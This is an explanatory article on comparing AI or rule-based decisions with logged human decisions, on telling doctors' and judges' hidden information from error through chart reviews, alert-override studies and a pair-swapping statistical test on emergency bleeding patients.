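# Human deviations from a rule in AI–human comparisons: telling hidden information from error

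## What a deviation can mean

To judge whether an AI system decides well, developers often run it on past cases and compare its decisions with logged human ones, such as which patients doctors admitted, which defendants judges released before trial, or which loans bank officers approved. Many of these AI systems follow a rule, which here means any fixed decision procedure, such as a clinical guideline, a cut-off on a risk score, or a traffic law. A deviation is a logged human decision that differs from what the rule prescribes for that case.

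*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges who received recommendations from a risk-assessment tool followed them 70% of the time. The other 30% could be bad decisions that an AI would have avoided, or the judge could have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down. The log can look the same in both cases. If the judge did notice something, an AI that follows the rule will tend to get that kind of case wrong whenever it comes up.

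### The comparison in symbols

The notation here follows, with small changes, that of *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which studied emergency-room decisions.

X is the record of a case, or the part of it that the rule uses. The rule turns X into a prescription, r(X). The human makes a decision D, which may depend on X and also on U, the hidden information, which is anything relevant that the human knew at the time but that is not in X. An outcome Y follows, such as whether the patient fell seriously ill. The evaluator has X and D, and usually Y for at least some cases, but not U. A deviation is a case where D differs from r(X). Look-alike cases are cases with the same X, or nearly the same. The rule prescribes the same thing for all of them, so if the human treated two of them differently, either the reason was something not in X or there was no good reason.

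The simplest way to score the human is to count how often D equals r(X). This assumes the answer. An AI that follows the rule scores 100% by construction, and Y appears nowhere in the calculation, so no fact about what happened to the patients could change the result. A doctor who used U perfectly would lose a point every time U mattered. (Taking the human log as the answer key and marking the AI against it has the mirror-image fault.)

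Scoring both the human and the algorithm against outcomes is better, but it still does not show whether the human had hidden information. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the outcome is X + U plus noise. An algorithm that sees only X predicts X, which is the best it can do. The expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs, predicting sign(X) + sign(U) plus some noise of the expert's own.

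Accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to what an expert knows. Suppose there is no noise, X is +10 or −10, and U is +1 or −1. The algorithm is always off by 1, and the expert is always off by 9. Yet this expert knows U exactly, and adding sign(U) to the algorithm's forecast would remove its error altogether. A second expert, who ignores U and predicts sign(X) alone, is off by 8 or 10. This expert is about as inaccurate as the first but has no information to add to the algorithm's forecast.

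### Five readings

A human who deviates from a rule may have information that the rule doesn't use. Doctors see how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks, but a dataset usually lacks this information (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, 2024). Judges learn things from dealing with defendants in the courtroom (Rambachan, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, 2022).

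A deviation can also mean that the human wanted something the rule doesn't account for. A rule built around one outcome ignores the others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) note in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges may care about racial inequities, or about violent crime in particular, while the algorithm they studied predicts overall crime risk. A loan officer can agree with the rule about every applicant's chance of default and still depart from it, because the officer weighs the lender's loss from a mistaken approval against the applicant's harm from a mistaken refusal differently. A deviation can also reflect the wishes of the person served. If the doctor and the rule both favor admitting a patient but the patient refuses, the log will still contain a deviation.

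Agreement scoring counts a deviation from the rule as an error, and there is good evidence that this is often correct. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem with judges' release decisions was that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. This kind of error is inconsistent, because the same case would have gone differently in another week. Errors can also be systematic. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would fail to appear in court. Their beliefs varied too little between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

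Some apparent deviations are recording errors. A clerk may enter an admission for a patient who was only waiting for a lift home. A test result that arrived an hour after the decision may be time-stamped before it. The entry for D is then right, but the entry for X is wrong. The evaluator can learn about the log from such errors, but not about the doctor.

Last, the case may lie outside the rule's scope. If an evaluator applies a guideline written for adults to a child's file, the resulting prescription is meaningless, and so is any deviation from it. The relevant fact need not be hidden, since the child's age is probably in the record. The remedy is to exclude the case from the comparison.

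More than one of these readings can apply within a courthouse, and even to a single decision. The review *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A model trained with additional information predicted those judges' decisions better and the underperforming judges' decisions worse, which is roughly what one would expect if only the better judges were using that information. The review also covers work on sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted deviations from the algorithm's advice. It treats the longer sentences for Black defendants as a possible sign of bias. A pattern by age is harder to interpret, because a judge who is more lenient with young defendants may be misjudging their risk, or may judge it correctly and think that youth deserves some mercy.

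Rambachan proved that the log can't be used to test for systematic mistakes without further assumptions. If every recorded characteristic may affect what the decision-maker wants, or if unobserved outcomes may take any value, then some combination of aims and private information makes any pattern of choices look rational. The evaluator therefore has to rule something out in advance. The New York analysis assumed that a defendant's race might affect what a judge wants, but that a history of missed court dates affects only the judge's estimate of risk. Rambachan also had to assume limits on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The 20% figure depends on assumptions like these.

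### Missing from the rule, or missing from the record

Hidden information comes in two kinds, which call for different remedies. One kind is in the hospital's records but not among the rule's inputs. The risk score in the emergency-room study uses nine inputs, while a hospital's file on a patient holds far more. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives the example of a physician's free-form notes, which can contain information that the tabular part of the record lacks. If a doctor kept a patient because of something in those notes, the hospital could give that information to the AI. The deviation is then evidence against this rule with these inputs, but little evidence about whether an AI could do the job.

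If the doctor kept the patient because of a grey face and a slow answer to a question, but recorded neither, a model could infer these signs only from indirect evidence in other entries. Someone would have to start recording them, or the AI would have to leave such cases to a person.

The evaluator can add lab results to X, then notes, then images, and check after each addition which deviations remain unexplained. Reviewers who reread the charts do much the same by hand.

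A deviation that looks like hidden information may come from better use of the inputs the rule already has. Alur, Raghavan and Shah allow that an expert may know something the inputs do not encode, may reason in a way the available models cannot represent, or both. For example, two patients can reach the same total on a points-based score, one through age and the other through low blood pressure. A doctor who treats them differently may be using nothing beyond the score's own inputs. Patients with equal totals are look-alikes only if the total is all the rule uses.

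### A worked example

Alur, Raghavan and Shah suggest a thought experiment about two patients with identical chest X-rays. If a physician correctly says that only one of them has a collapsed lung, the physician either has information that the X-ray lacks or was lucky. The natural next step is to look at many such patients.

Suppose 100 patients in an emergency department are the same in everything the rule uses. The rule would send all of them home, but the doctors keep 10.

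| | Fell seriously ill | Stayed well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the doctors | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sent home | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All | 17 | 83 | 100 |

An evaluator who scores by agreement gives the doctors 90% and counts their 10 deviations as errors, but the outcomes suggest that most were not. Of the 10 patients the doctors kept, 8 fell seriously ill, compared with 9 of the 90 they sent home. If the doctors had picked 10 of the 100 patients at random, they would probably have kept one or two of the 17 who fell ill, and the chance of keeping eight or more would have been about 1 in 200,000. Something the rule does not use guided their choice. A formal test of whether deviations predict outcomes builds on this comparison. An AI that scores 100% for agreement would have sent home all 17, while the doctors sent home 9 of them and kept 2 people who turned out not to need it.

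If only 1 of the 10 had fallen ill, the rate would be 10% in both groups, and the deviations would not help predict illness. Even then, the deviations might not be errors, because the doctors might have kept people who had nobody at home to look after them.

The most important assumption in the example is that keeping a patient does not change the recorded outcome. But hospitals keep patients in order to change it. If treatment on the ward had prevented the illness in 7 of the 8 kept patients who fell ill, the table would show 1 illness among the 10 kept patients, the same rate as among those sent home. The data would then no longer show the doctors' good judgement. The bias can also run the other way, if nurses on a ward notice illness that would be missed at home.

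Alur, Raghavan and Shah avoid the difficulty by considering only problems where the prediction does not affect the outcome. A diagnosis may influence later treatment, but it does not change whether the patient has the disease at the time of diagnosis. In the emergency-room study, Alur, Laine and colleagues used as their outcome whether the patient should, in retrospect, have been hospitalised. This is closer to what an evaluator wants to know than whether the patient got worse, but its accuracy depends on how well the retrospective judgement accounts for the effects of treatment.

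The example also requires that the hospital learn about illness equally well in both groups, including among people who went home and fell ill elsewhere, that the decision was about serious illness, and that keeping one patient doesn't take a bed from another. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, states a general condition that covers the last point: the outcome for a case depends only on the decision applied to that case, not on who or what made it or on decisions about other cases. This is weaker than assuming that the decision has no effect. Hospital care can make patients better, as long as a bed helps them equally whether an AI or a doctor orders it.

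### Outcomes that nobody saw

Each patient in the example has two possible outcomes, written Y(keep) if the patient is kept and Y(home) if the patient is sent home. Only the outcome under the actual decision happens. The outcome that would have happened under the other choice is called the counterfactual outcome. To call the doctors right about the 8 patients, an evaluator needs to know how those patients would have fared at home. The worked example avoided this problem by assuming that Y(keep) and Y(home) are equal, so the outcome the hospital observed gave the value of both.

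Often the data lack even a stand-in for the outcome. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the situation where outcomes are recorded only for cases in which the human made a particular choice. In their example of bail, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant. A detained defendant cannot fail to appear, so the data don't show whether that defendant would have returned if released.

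As a result, only some deviations can be checked. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment data to check. An evaluator who uses only the checkable cases therefore counts all the bad loans the AI would have avoided but none of the bad loans it would have added.

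Hidden information makes it unreliable to fill in refused applicants' missing outcomes by assuming that they would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same X. If the officer refused one of two applicants with the same X because of U, the refused applicant probably differs from the approved one in a way that matters for repayment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes missing outcomes and hidden information as compounding each other in this way.

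The gap can be large. Balachandar and colleagues used health data on 54,746 British women under 45. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and about 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The other half had no test result. Balachandar and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, the untested patients in a dataset like this could all have the disease or all be free of it.

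### The broken leg

The debate over when a person should overrule a formula is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical procedures and gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula. The broken leg is U because it affects the outcome, the observer knows about it, and it is too rare to have been included in the formula.

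It is also an unusually favourable case for the human, because the fact is certain and its effect on cinema-going is close to certain. When a doctor senses that a patient looks unwell, both the impression and its bearing on the outcome are less certain. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions like this one, and are wrong to overrule it more often than they are right.

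People who have hidden information can still make decisions worse by deviating from a rule. Suppose a rule is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. A human overrules it in 40 of the 100 cases where it is wrong and in 90 of the 900 where it is right. The rule was wrong in 31% of the cases where the human overruled it and in only 7% of the rest, so the deviations carry information about when the rule is wrong. But they also reduce the number of correct decisions from 900 to 850, because they correct 40 decisions and introduce 90 errors. The human had useful information but overruled the rule too often, mostly on evidence too weak to justify it.

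*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface to the book, in which Meehl referred to an analysis of 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. This is strong evidence against letting people overrule formulas whenever they like, but much weaker evidence that the clinicians had seen nothing the formulas lacked. The human in the thousand cases above had some information the formula lacked and would still have lost.

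## Checking what the record left out: reviews of doctors' exceptions

The most direct way for an evaluator to find out why doctors departed from a rule is to take a sample of deviations, have clinicians read the rest of each file, and perhaps ask the doctors themselves. The reason may be in a free-text note, in a letter from another hospital, or only in the doctor's memory.

Health researchers have long used this method to check whether quality measures are fair to doctors. A quality measure is a rule for every patient of a certain kind, such as the rule that people who have had a heart attack should take a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Software searches the records for eligible patients who are not on the drug. It reports an exception if it finds a coded reason, such as an allergy, and a quality failure otherwise.

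The Cardio-HIT study checked such reports by hand. It applied four measures, each about a recommended drug, to 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five practices in 2006 and 2007. Researchers read 592 randomly chosen records in which the software had reported a failure. In 74.6% of them, they found either an exception that the software had missed or a prescription for the drug. *Implementation of EHR-Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* (2012), a later study of similar measures, describes the other 25.4% as actual failures. The software was more reliable when it reported an exception. The researchers read 538 of those records and agreed with the software in 92.6% of them.

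The 74.6% combines cases with an exception, which gave the doctor a possible reason to deviate, and cases with a prescription, in which the doctor had followed the rule and the apparent deviation was a recording error. An evaluator should keep the two separate.

### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose software checks 1,000 patients and reports 200 failures, a rate of 20%. If reading the files explains 74.6% of them, 149 drop out and 51 remain:

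20% × (1 − 0.746) = 5.1%

The 95% confidence interval for the explained share in Cardio-HIT ran from 71.1% to 78.1%, which puts the corrected rate between 4.4% and 5.8%. The software's exceptions need a small upward correction. In Cardio-HIT, 3.5% of patients with a recommended drug had an exception and no prescription. At that rate, the 1,000 patients would include 35 exceptions, and reviewers would reject about 3 of them. If all 3 were failures, the corrected rate would rise to 5.4%.

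This calculation assumes that reviewers can always decide. If they cannot tell in one case out of ten, and the other nine-tenths split as before, the 200 reported failures look like this:

| | Explained | Not explained | Cannot tell | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers always decide | 149 | 51 | 0 | 5.1% |
| Unsure of one in ten | 134 | 46 | 20 | 4.6% to 6.6% |

The lower figure is the rate if every doubtful case is explained, and the upper figure is the rate if none is. The gap of two percentage points is more than 40% of the lower figure, though it is small beside the original 20%. Splitting the doubtful cases in the same proportion as the rest would bring the rate back to 5.1%, but this assumes that they resemble the rest. They may not, since reviewers are most likely to be unsure where the doctor wrote little, so it is better to report the range.

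The evaluator also has to decide how to count the explained cases. Quality programmes often remove exceptions from the calculation. If all 149 explained cases were exceptions, 51 failures would remain among 851 patients, or 6.0%. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* objects that removal gives no credit to a doctor who recognised that the standard treatment was wrong for a patient. The objection is stronger when the comparison is with an AI, because an AI that follows the rule and cannot see the exceptions would have recommended the drug for those patients. Removing them leaves out the cases in which the doctor was right and the AI would have been wrong.

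An evaluator also cannot apply the 74.6% to another rule or hospital. An earlier study at one large practice, *Assessing the validity of national quality measures for coronary artery disease*, found that free-text notes explained between 15% and 81% of apparent failures, depending on the measure. If the reported failure rate were 20%, removing those shares would leave 17% or 3.8%. *Testing the Use of Data Drawn from the Electronic Health Record* covered a scan for patients with sickle cell anaemia. When the software reported that a patient had not had the scan, reviewers agreed 89% of the time on average, but only 55% at the worst site. Some patients there had gone elsewhere for the scan, and their results were in the file only as scanned paper documents.

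### Which cases to read

A random sample of deviations is enough to estimate how many of them have a reason. But it may contain few cases from any one doctor, and a doctor who deviates constantly may be doing something different from one who deviates twice a year. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* studied warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. It drew 200 of its 300 cases from the prescribers who overrode warnings most often and 100 from the rest. A sample like this needs reweighting before it can represent all deviations.

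A worse drawback of reading only deviations is that it misses cases where the doctor and the rule are both wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports a review of 382 medication warnings, of which doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the accepted warnings were not. An evaluator who read only the overrides would not have seen any of these. The researchers chose drugs whose warnings doctors often override, so warnings in general may be relevant more often.

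In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared doctors directly with an AI and sampled both agreements and disagreements. At the virtual clinic they studied, the AI questions patients by chat, reads their health records and recommends a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides. Of 461 visits in June and July 2024, the doctor and the AI agreed fully in 262 and differed in the other 199. Reviewers read all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements, so each of those 85 counted as 3.08 visits in the results.

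### Notes, interviews and recordings

Reviewers can find only what somebody wrote in the chart. In *Reasons for Not Prescribing Guideline-recommended Medications to Adults With Heart Failure*, Steinman, Dimaano and colleagues (2013) measured how much charts leave out. They studied 295 American veterans with heart failure who were not taking at least one of two recommended kinds of drug. The researchers looked in every patient's chart for a recorded reason, then interviewed 62 clinicians about patients in the group.

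The charts yielded 0.8 reasons per patient and the interviews 1.6. The charts documented medical reasons, such as poor kidney function or low blood pressure, fairly well. Most of the reasons missing from the charts were contextual, such as a patient's dislike of pills or another doctor managing the heart condition. Charts contained a contextual reason for 11% to 17% of patients, depending on the drug, while clinicians gave one for 64% to 70% of the patients they discussed.

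Note-keeping also varied across the study's four sites. The share of patients with a documented reason ranged from 43% to 80%, and differences between the sites' patients did not account for the gap. A comparison based on charts would therefore make doctors who document less appear to make more errors.

Interviews, by contrast, can produce too many reasons. Every clinician whom Steinman and colleagues interviewed gave at least one, so having a reason did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Of those who answered a question about confidence, 86% were moderately or very confident that they had decided correctly. Clinicians may have thought of some reasons only when the interviewer asked. Asking doctors to record their reasons when they make the decision would help with this. Only about half of the invited clinicians took part, and the others may have been less able to justify their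 decisions.

A recording of a visit doesn't depend on the doctor's notes or memory. The reviewers in the virtual clinic study had a transcript of each video visit and the patient's answers to the AI's questions, and they spent about 20 minutes on each case. They rated the AI's recommendation higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's decision higher in 11.3%, and scored the two equally in the rest. If all the unequal scores fell among the 199 disagreements, the AI's recommendation was rated higher in about half of those and the doctor's decision in about a quarter.

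Zeltzer and colleagues concluded that the AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, and that the doctors were better at adapting when new information came up during the visit. The AI had made its recommendation before the visit started, so anything the patient said on video was hidden from it. Reviewers could see some of this information in the transcript, but the transcript would not have shown them that a patient looked ill.

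### What counts as a good reason

Stephen Persell and colleagues asked a panel of doctors to judge the reasons other doctors gave for departing from 16 quality measures. Over seven months in 2008, doctors entered 650 medical exceptions in response to software prompts, 36 of them without a medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. These figures are from the journal abstract, as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010).

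The doctors look somewhat worse if all 650 original exceptions are counted, because the 575 behind the 93.6% figure are only 88% of that total. The results also depend on the rule. The panel found 10.8% of the diabetes exceptions inappropriate, but only 0.6% of those for preventive care. When the panel told doctors about their 19 inappropriate exceptions, 8 changed the patient's treatment, which suggests they accepted that they had been wrong. Each review took less than five minutes, but producing one change in care took 65 reviews.

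In the later coronary study, a similar panel judged 87.3% of 166 exceptions appropriate. Part of the difference may come from how this panel treated missing answers. When a chart was unclear, a reviewer wrote to the doctor, and if the doctor did not reply, the panel counted the exception as inappropriate. Doctors therefore had a motive to answer, but a missing reply was counted as an error. An evaluator who wants to know how often doctors were wrong should put those cases under "cannot tell".

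Research on medication warnings shows how much a review's results can depend on the standard reviewers apply. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy or of an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction warnings, in which reviewers called from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. Doctors probably don't differ that much from one hospital to the next. The studies covered different warnings, and reviewers disagree about what justifies an override.

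*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) classed an override as inappropriate if the two drugs put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare that harm was. By this strict standard, none of the 15 overrides of interaction warnings was appropriate. Many of the warnings concerned disturbances of heart rhythm, and the patients were in intensive care under close monitoring. An override could therefore be classed as inappropriate even if the doctor knew the risk, judged it small and planned to watch the heart monitor. A review that uses such a standard mostly measures whether doctors agree with a second rule. The researchers acknowledge that interviews might have brought out considerations they missed.

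Patient refusal needs its own category because it justifies the doctor in not prescribing a drug but is not evidence of whether the drug would have helped. An AI that recommended the drug may have been right about the medicine. If the evaluator counts refusals as hidden information about risk, the rule will look medically worse than it is. Refusals are also common. In English general practices in 2008–09, they made up 30% of recorded exceptions to quality measures, compared with 19% for medical reasons not to give a treatment.

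Some apparent refusals are also less definite than they sound. In the study by Steinman and colleagues, clinicians cited the patient's attitude or failure to take medicines for 13 patients. For at least 9 of them, the clinicians described a general dislike of medication, not taking it, or missed follow-up. These are clinicians' impressions of patients who may never have heard the reasons for taking this particular drug.

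### Good reasons that nobody used

A reviewer may find a good reason for an exception in the patient's chart even if that reason played no part in the doctor's decision. Among Steinman and colleagues' patients with no documented reason, between 20% and 27% had a medical condition that could have justified leaving the drug out. The doctor may have left it out because of the condition without writing that down, or may have forgotten the drug. Such conditions also often leave room for choice. In Cardio-HIT, doctors prescribed the recommended drug to many patients who qualified for an exception.

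In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 allergy warnings at a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, often after the allergy was recorded. If a patient has tolerated earlier doses, that is a good reason to override an allergy warning, so chart reviewers might well conclude that most of these overrides were justified.

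But prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the warnings when the hospital had no earlier dose on record. If they had been checking for earlier doses, the two rates should have differed more. Masud and colleagues suggest that prescribers may override warnings out of habit. Many overrides could still be correct, because the warnings are usually wrong. But a doctor who overrides every warning adds no information about which ones to take seriously, and an AI could match the 70% by looking up past doses.

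The menu options that doctors select to explain an override are weak evidence for the same reason. In the Alabama data, the most common choice, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless option, such as the default. A rarely used option can be more informative. In the 2018 study, prescribers chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 1% of overrides, apparently on purpose. Reviewers found 40 of 48 such overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but they still had to check them, as they did with the 15 interaction warnings.

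Money and scrutiny can also lead doctors to record reasons they had previously left out, or to look for new ones. In the later coronary study, doctors began to receive monthly lists of their patients who lacked a recommended drug, and learned that 1.5% of their pay would depend on quality scores. Scores then rose on all four measures. On three of them, the whole rise came from doctors recording more exceptions, and prescribing did not increase. The doctors may have been writing down reasons they already had, or searching the file for something that would remove a patient from the list. The panel's finding that most exceptions were appropriate somewhat supports the first explanation, but doctors could also have thought of medically sound reasons only after the list arrived.

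### What the reviewers know, and who they are

Knowing how a case ended affects how reviewers judge the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well, even though they had all the information the decision-maker had. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored written cases that were identical except for the outcome in the last sentence. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

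Reviewers should see only what was on file when the doctor decided, because later notes, test results and prescriptions can reveal the outcome even if the outcome itself has been deleted. A fuller file can also make matters worse. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* warns that reviewers who know of a bad outcome may search for signs that confirm it, such as odd features in a heart tracing that meant little at the time.

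Reviewers should also not know which decision came from the doctor and which from the AI. In the virtual clinic study they did know, and they were employees of K Health, the company that built the AI and paid for the study, so any bias may well have favoured the AI. When doctors review colleagues, the more obvious worry is leniency. High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule this out, because two lenient reviewers will agree with each other. One test is to alter some files so that the doctor appears to have followed the rule, and see whether reviewers defend that choice just as readily.

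A stronger check compares the reviewers' verdicts with what happened to patients. In a study of six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overridden warnings by criteria set in advance and found 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers who had not seen those verdicts then looked for harm from the drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The pharmacists' verdicts evidently reflected real differences in danger, although nearly all the injuries were only possibly caused by the drug. Few researchers make this check. Of the 44 studies of interaction warnings that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes.

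## Testing whether deviations predict outcomes

An evaluator can also look for hidden information without asking anyone for reasons. The worked example compared outcomes among 100 look-alike patients, but real hospitals rarely have 100 patients with the same record. In 2023, Alur and colleagues proposed a test that needs only pairs of look-alikes and adds up the small amount of evidence from each pair.

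The test starts by supposing that the doctors add nothing beyond X, the inputs that the rule uses. Their decisions may still vary among look-alikes, because one doctor is more cautious than another or was more tired that night, but this variation has nothing to do with who falls ill. In symbols:

Y ⊥ D | X

This means the outcome Y is independent of the decision D given X. For patients with the same X, knowing the doctor's decision does not help predict the outcome. Statisticians call a test of this claim a conditional-independence test.

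If the data contradict the statement, D contains information about Y that X lacks. No algorithm that uses only X could supply that information, so the evaluator does not have to choose one for the comparison. Whenever the doctors kept one patient in a pair and sent the other home, one of the two decisions was a deviation.

### Swapping the decisions

The test has four steps.

1. Find the two cases with the most similar records and pair them. Do the same with the remaining cases until there are L pairs.
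2. Compute the loss in the real data, for example the number of patients whom the doctors kept unnecessarily or wrongly sent home.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions and leave the records and outcomes where they are. Then recompute the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000, and count how often the shuffled data have a lower loss than the real data. Break ties at random, so that on average a tie counts as half.

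The resulting share is within about 0.001 of the p-value, which is the chance that doctors with no hidden information would have done this well by luck. If two patients have identical records and the doctors knew nothing else useful, chance determined which patient got which decision, so the swapped version was as likely as the real one. The evaluator doesn't need to model how the doctors decide.

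Alur and colleagues tried the test on simulated data from their toy model of an expert who knows U but forecasts badly. The expert's mean squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. With 100 pairs from 1,000 cases, the test still detected the expert's use of U in 94% of the simulated datasets. When they matched cases on U as well as X, so that nothing was hidden, it gave a false alarm in 3%.

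### The bleeding patients

The real data came from 3,617 patients who arrived at one of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The rule was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about a patient, such as haemoglobin, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted, into a total from 0 to 23. Guidelines allow patients who score 0 or 1 to go home. Alur and colleagues counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

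| Who or what decides | Share admitted | Accuracy | Share of bad outcomes admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Admit scores above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Admit scores above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Admit scores above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Admit scores above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Admitting only patients who score above 7 is far more accurate than the doctors' decisions. But it would mean sending home 27% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome, which no hospital would accept. Admitting patients who score above 1 is a more realistic alternative, because it admits fewer patients than the doctors did and misses only slightly more bad outcomes. An evaluator who stopped there might well conclude that the doctors' judgment added nothing.

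The swaps gave a different picture:

| Pairs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Most pairs have no effect on the result. If the doctors admitted both patients, swapping the decisions changes nothing, and if both patients had the same outcome, swapping only moves an error from one to the other. A pair is informative only if both the decisions and the outcomes differed. Of the 1,000 pairs, 44 were informative. In 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. Coin tosses would give about 22 of each, and the chance of a split as favourable to the doctors as 42 to 2 is less than one in ten billion. (With 1,000 shuffles, the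 smallest p-value the test can give is about 0.001.)

Every informative swap adds or removes both one unnecessary admission and one wrong discharge, so the p-value does not depend on how the evaluator weighs the two kinds of error. Someone who thinks a missed bleed is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary night in hospital will get the same p-value as someone who thinks they are equally bad.

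So the doctors were less accurate than a simple cut-off, even though they knew something that the score's inputs did not contain. This can happen because accuracy depends on how cautious the doctors are as well as on what they know. Doctors who admit 86% of patients when only 42% have a bad outcome will make many unnecessary admissions, however well they choose whom not to admit.

### One row by hand

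The row for 100 pairs is small enough to check by hand. Only six swaps matter, five that add errors and one that removes them. Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results.

The shuffled data beat the real data only if the coin swaps the one pair that removes errors and none of the other five. That is 1 result in 64. The two tie if there are no swaps at all, or if the error-removing swap occurs together with exactly one of the other five. That is 1 + 5 = 6 results. In the remaining 57, the shuffled data do worse. Counting ties as half:

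1/64 + ½ × 6/64 = 4/64 ≈ 0.06

The reported 0.061 differs slightly because it comes from random shuffles. With so few informative pairs, the treatment of ties matters a lot. Counting every tie against the doctors would give 7/64, or 0.11.

At the usual 0.05 threshold, doctors who pass by a wide margin with 1,000 pairs fail with 100. Three informative pairs are never enough, because even if all three favour the doctors, the p-value is half of 1/8, or about 0.06. Four pairs are enough if all four favour the doctors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

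### What a positive result leaves open

A positive result applies to the doctors' decisions as a whole and does not show that any single deviation was right. In 2 of the 44 informative pairs, the doctors admitted the wrong patient, and nothing in X distinguishes those pairs from the others. Some of the 42 successes may also have been luck, since doctors who knew the answer in 40 pairs and guessed in the other 4 would get 42 right on average.

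*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) does try to pick out individual decisions. For each judge, the researchers collected the simple decision trees that best fit that judge's rulings, then looked for rulings that none of the trees could explain. They say such a ruling could result from evidence missing from the database, incorrect data, bias, corruption, or randomness. As with the doctors' exceptions, finding the reason meant going back to the paperwork. Court forms helped explain some of the rulings. In one case the judge had information from outside the dataset, and in another the dataset was wrong about pending charges.

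The bleeding test compared the doctors with only the score's nine inputs, so its result also does not show that the information was missing from the whole record. The score leaves out blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely. A patient's use of them may be in the hospital's files, or the doctor may have learned of it only by asking.

The doctors might also have used more detail from the nine inputs than the score, which sorts haemoglobin and other measurements into broad bands. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the exact values instead of the bands. With 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps added errors and 6 removed them, so the bands do not seem to explain the result, although no two patients matched exactly on these values. To find out whether the information was in the notes or test results, an evaluator would have to match patients on those too, and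 would soon run out of similar patients.

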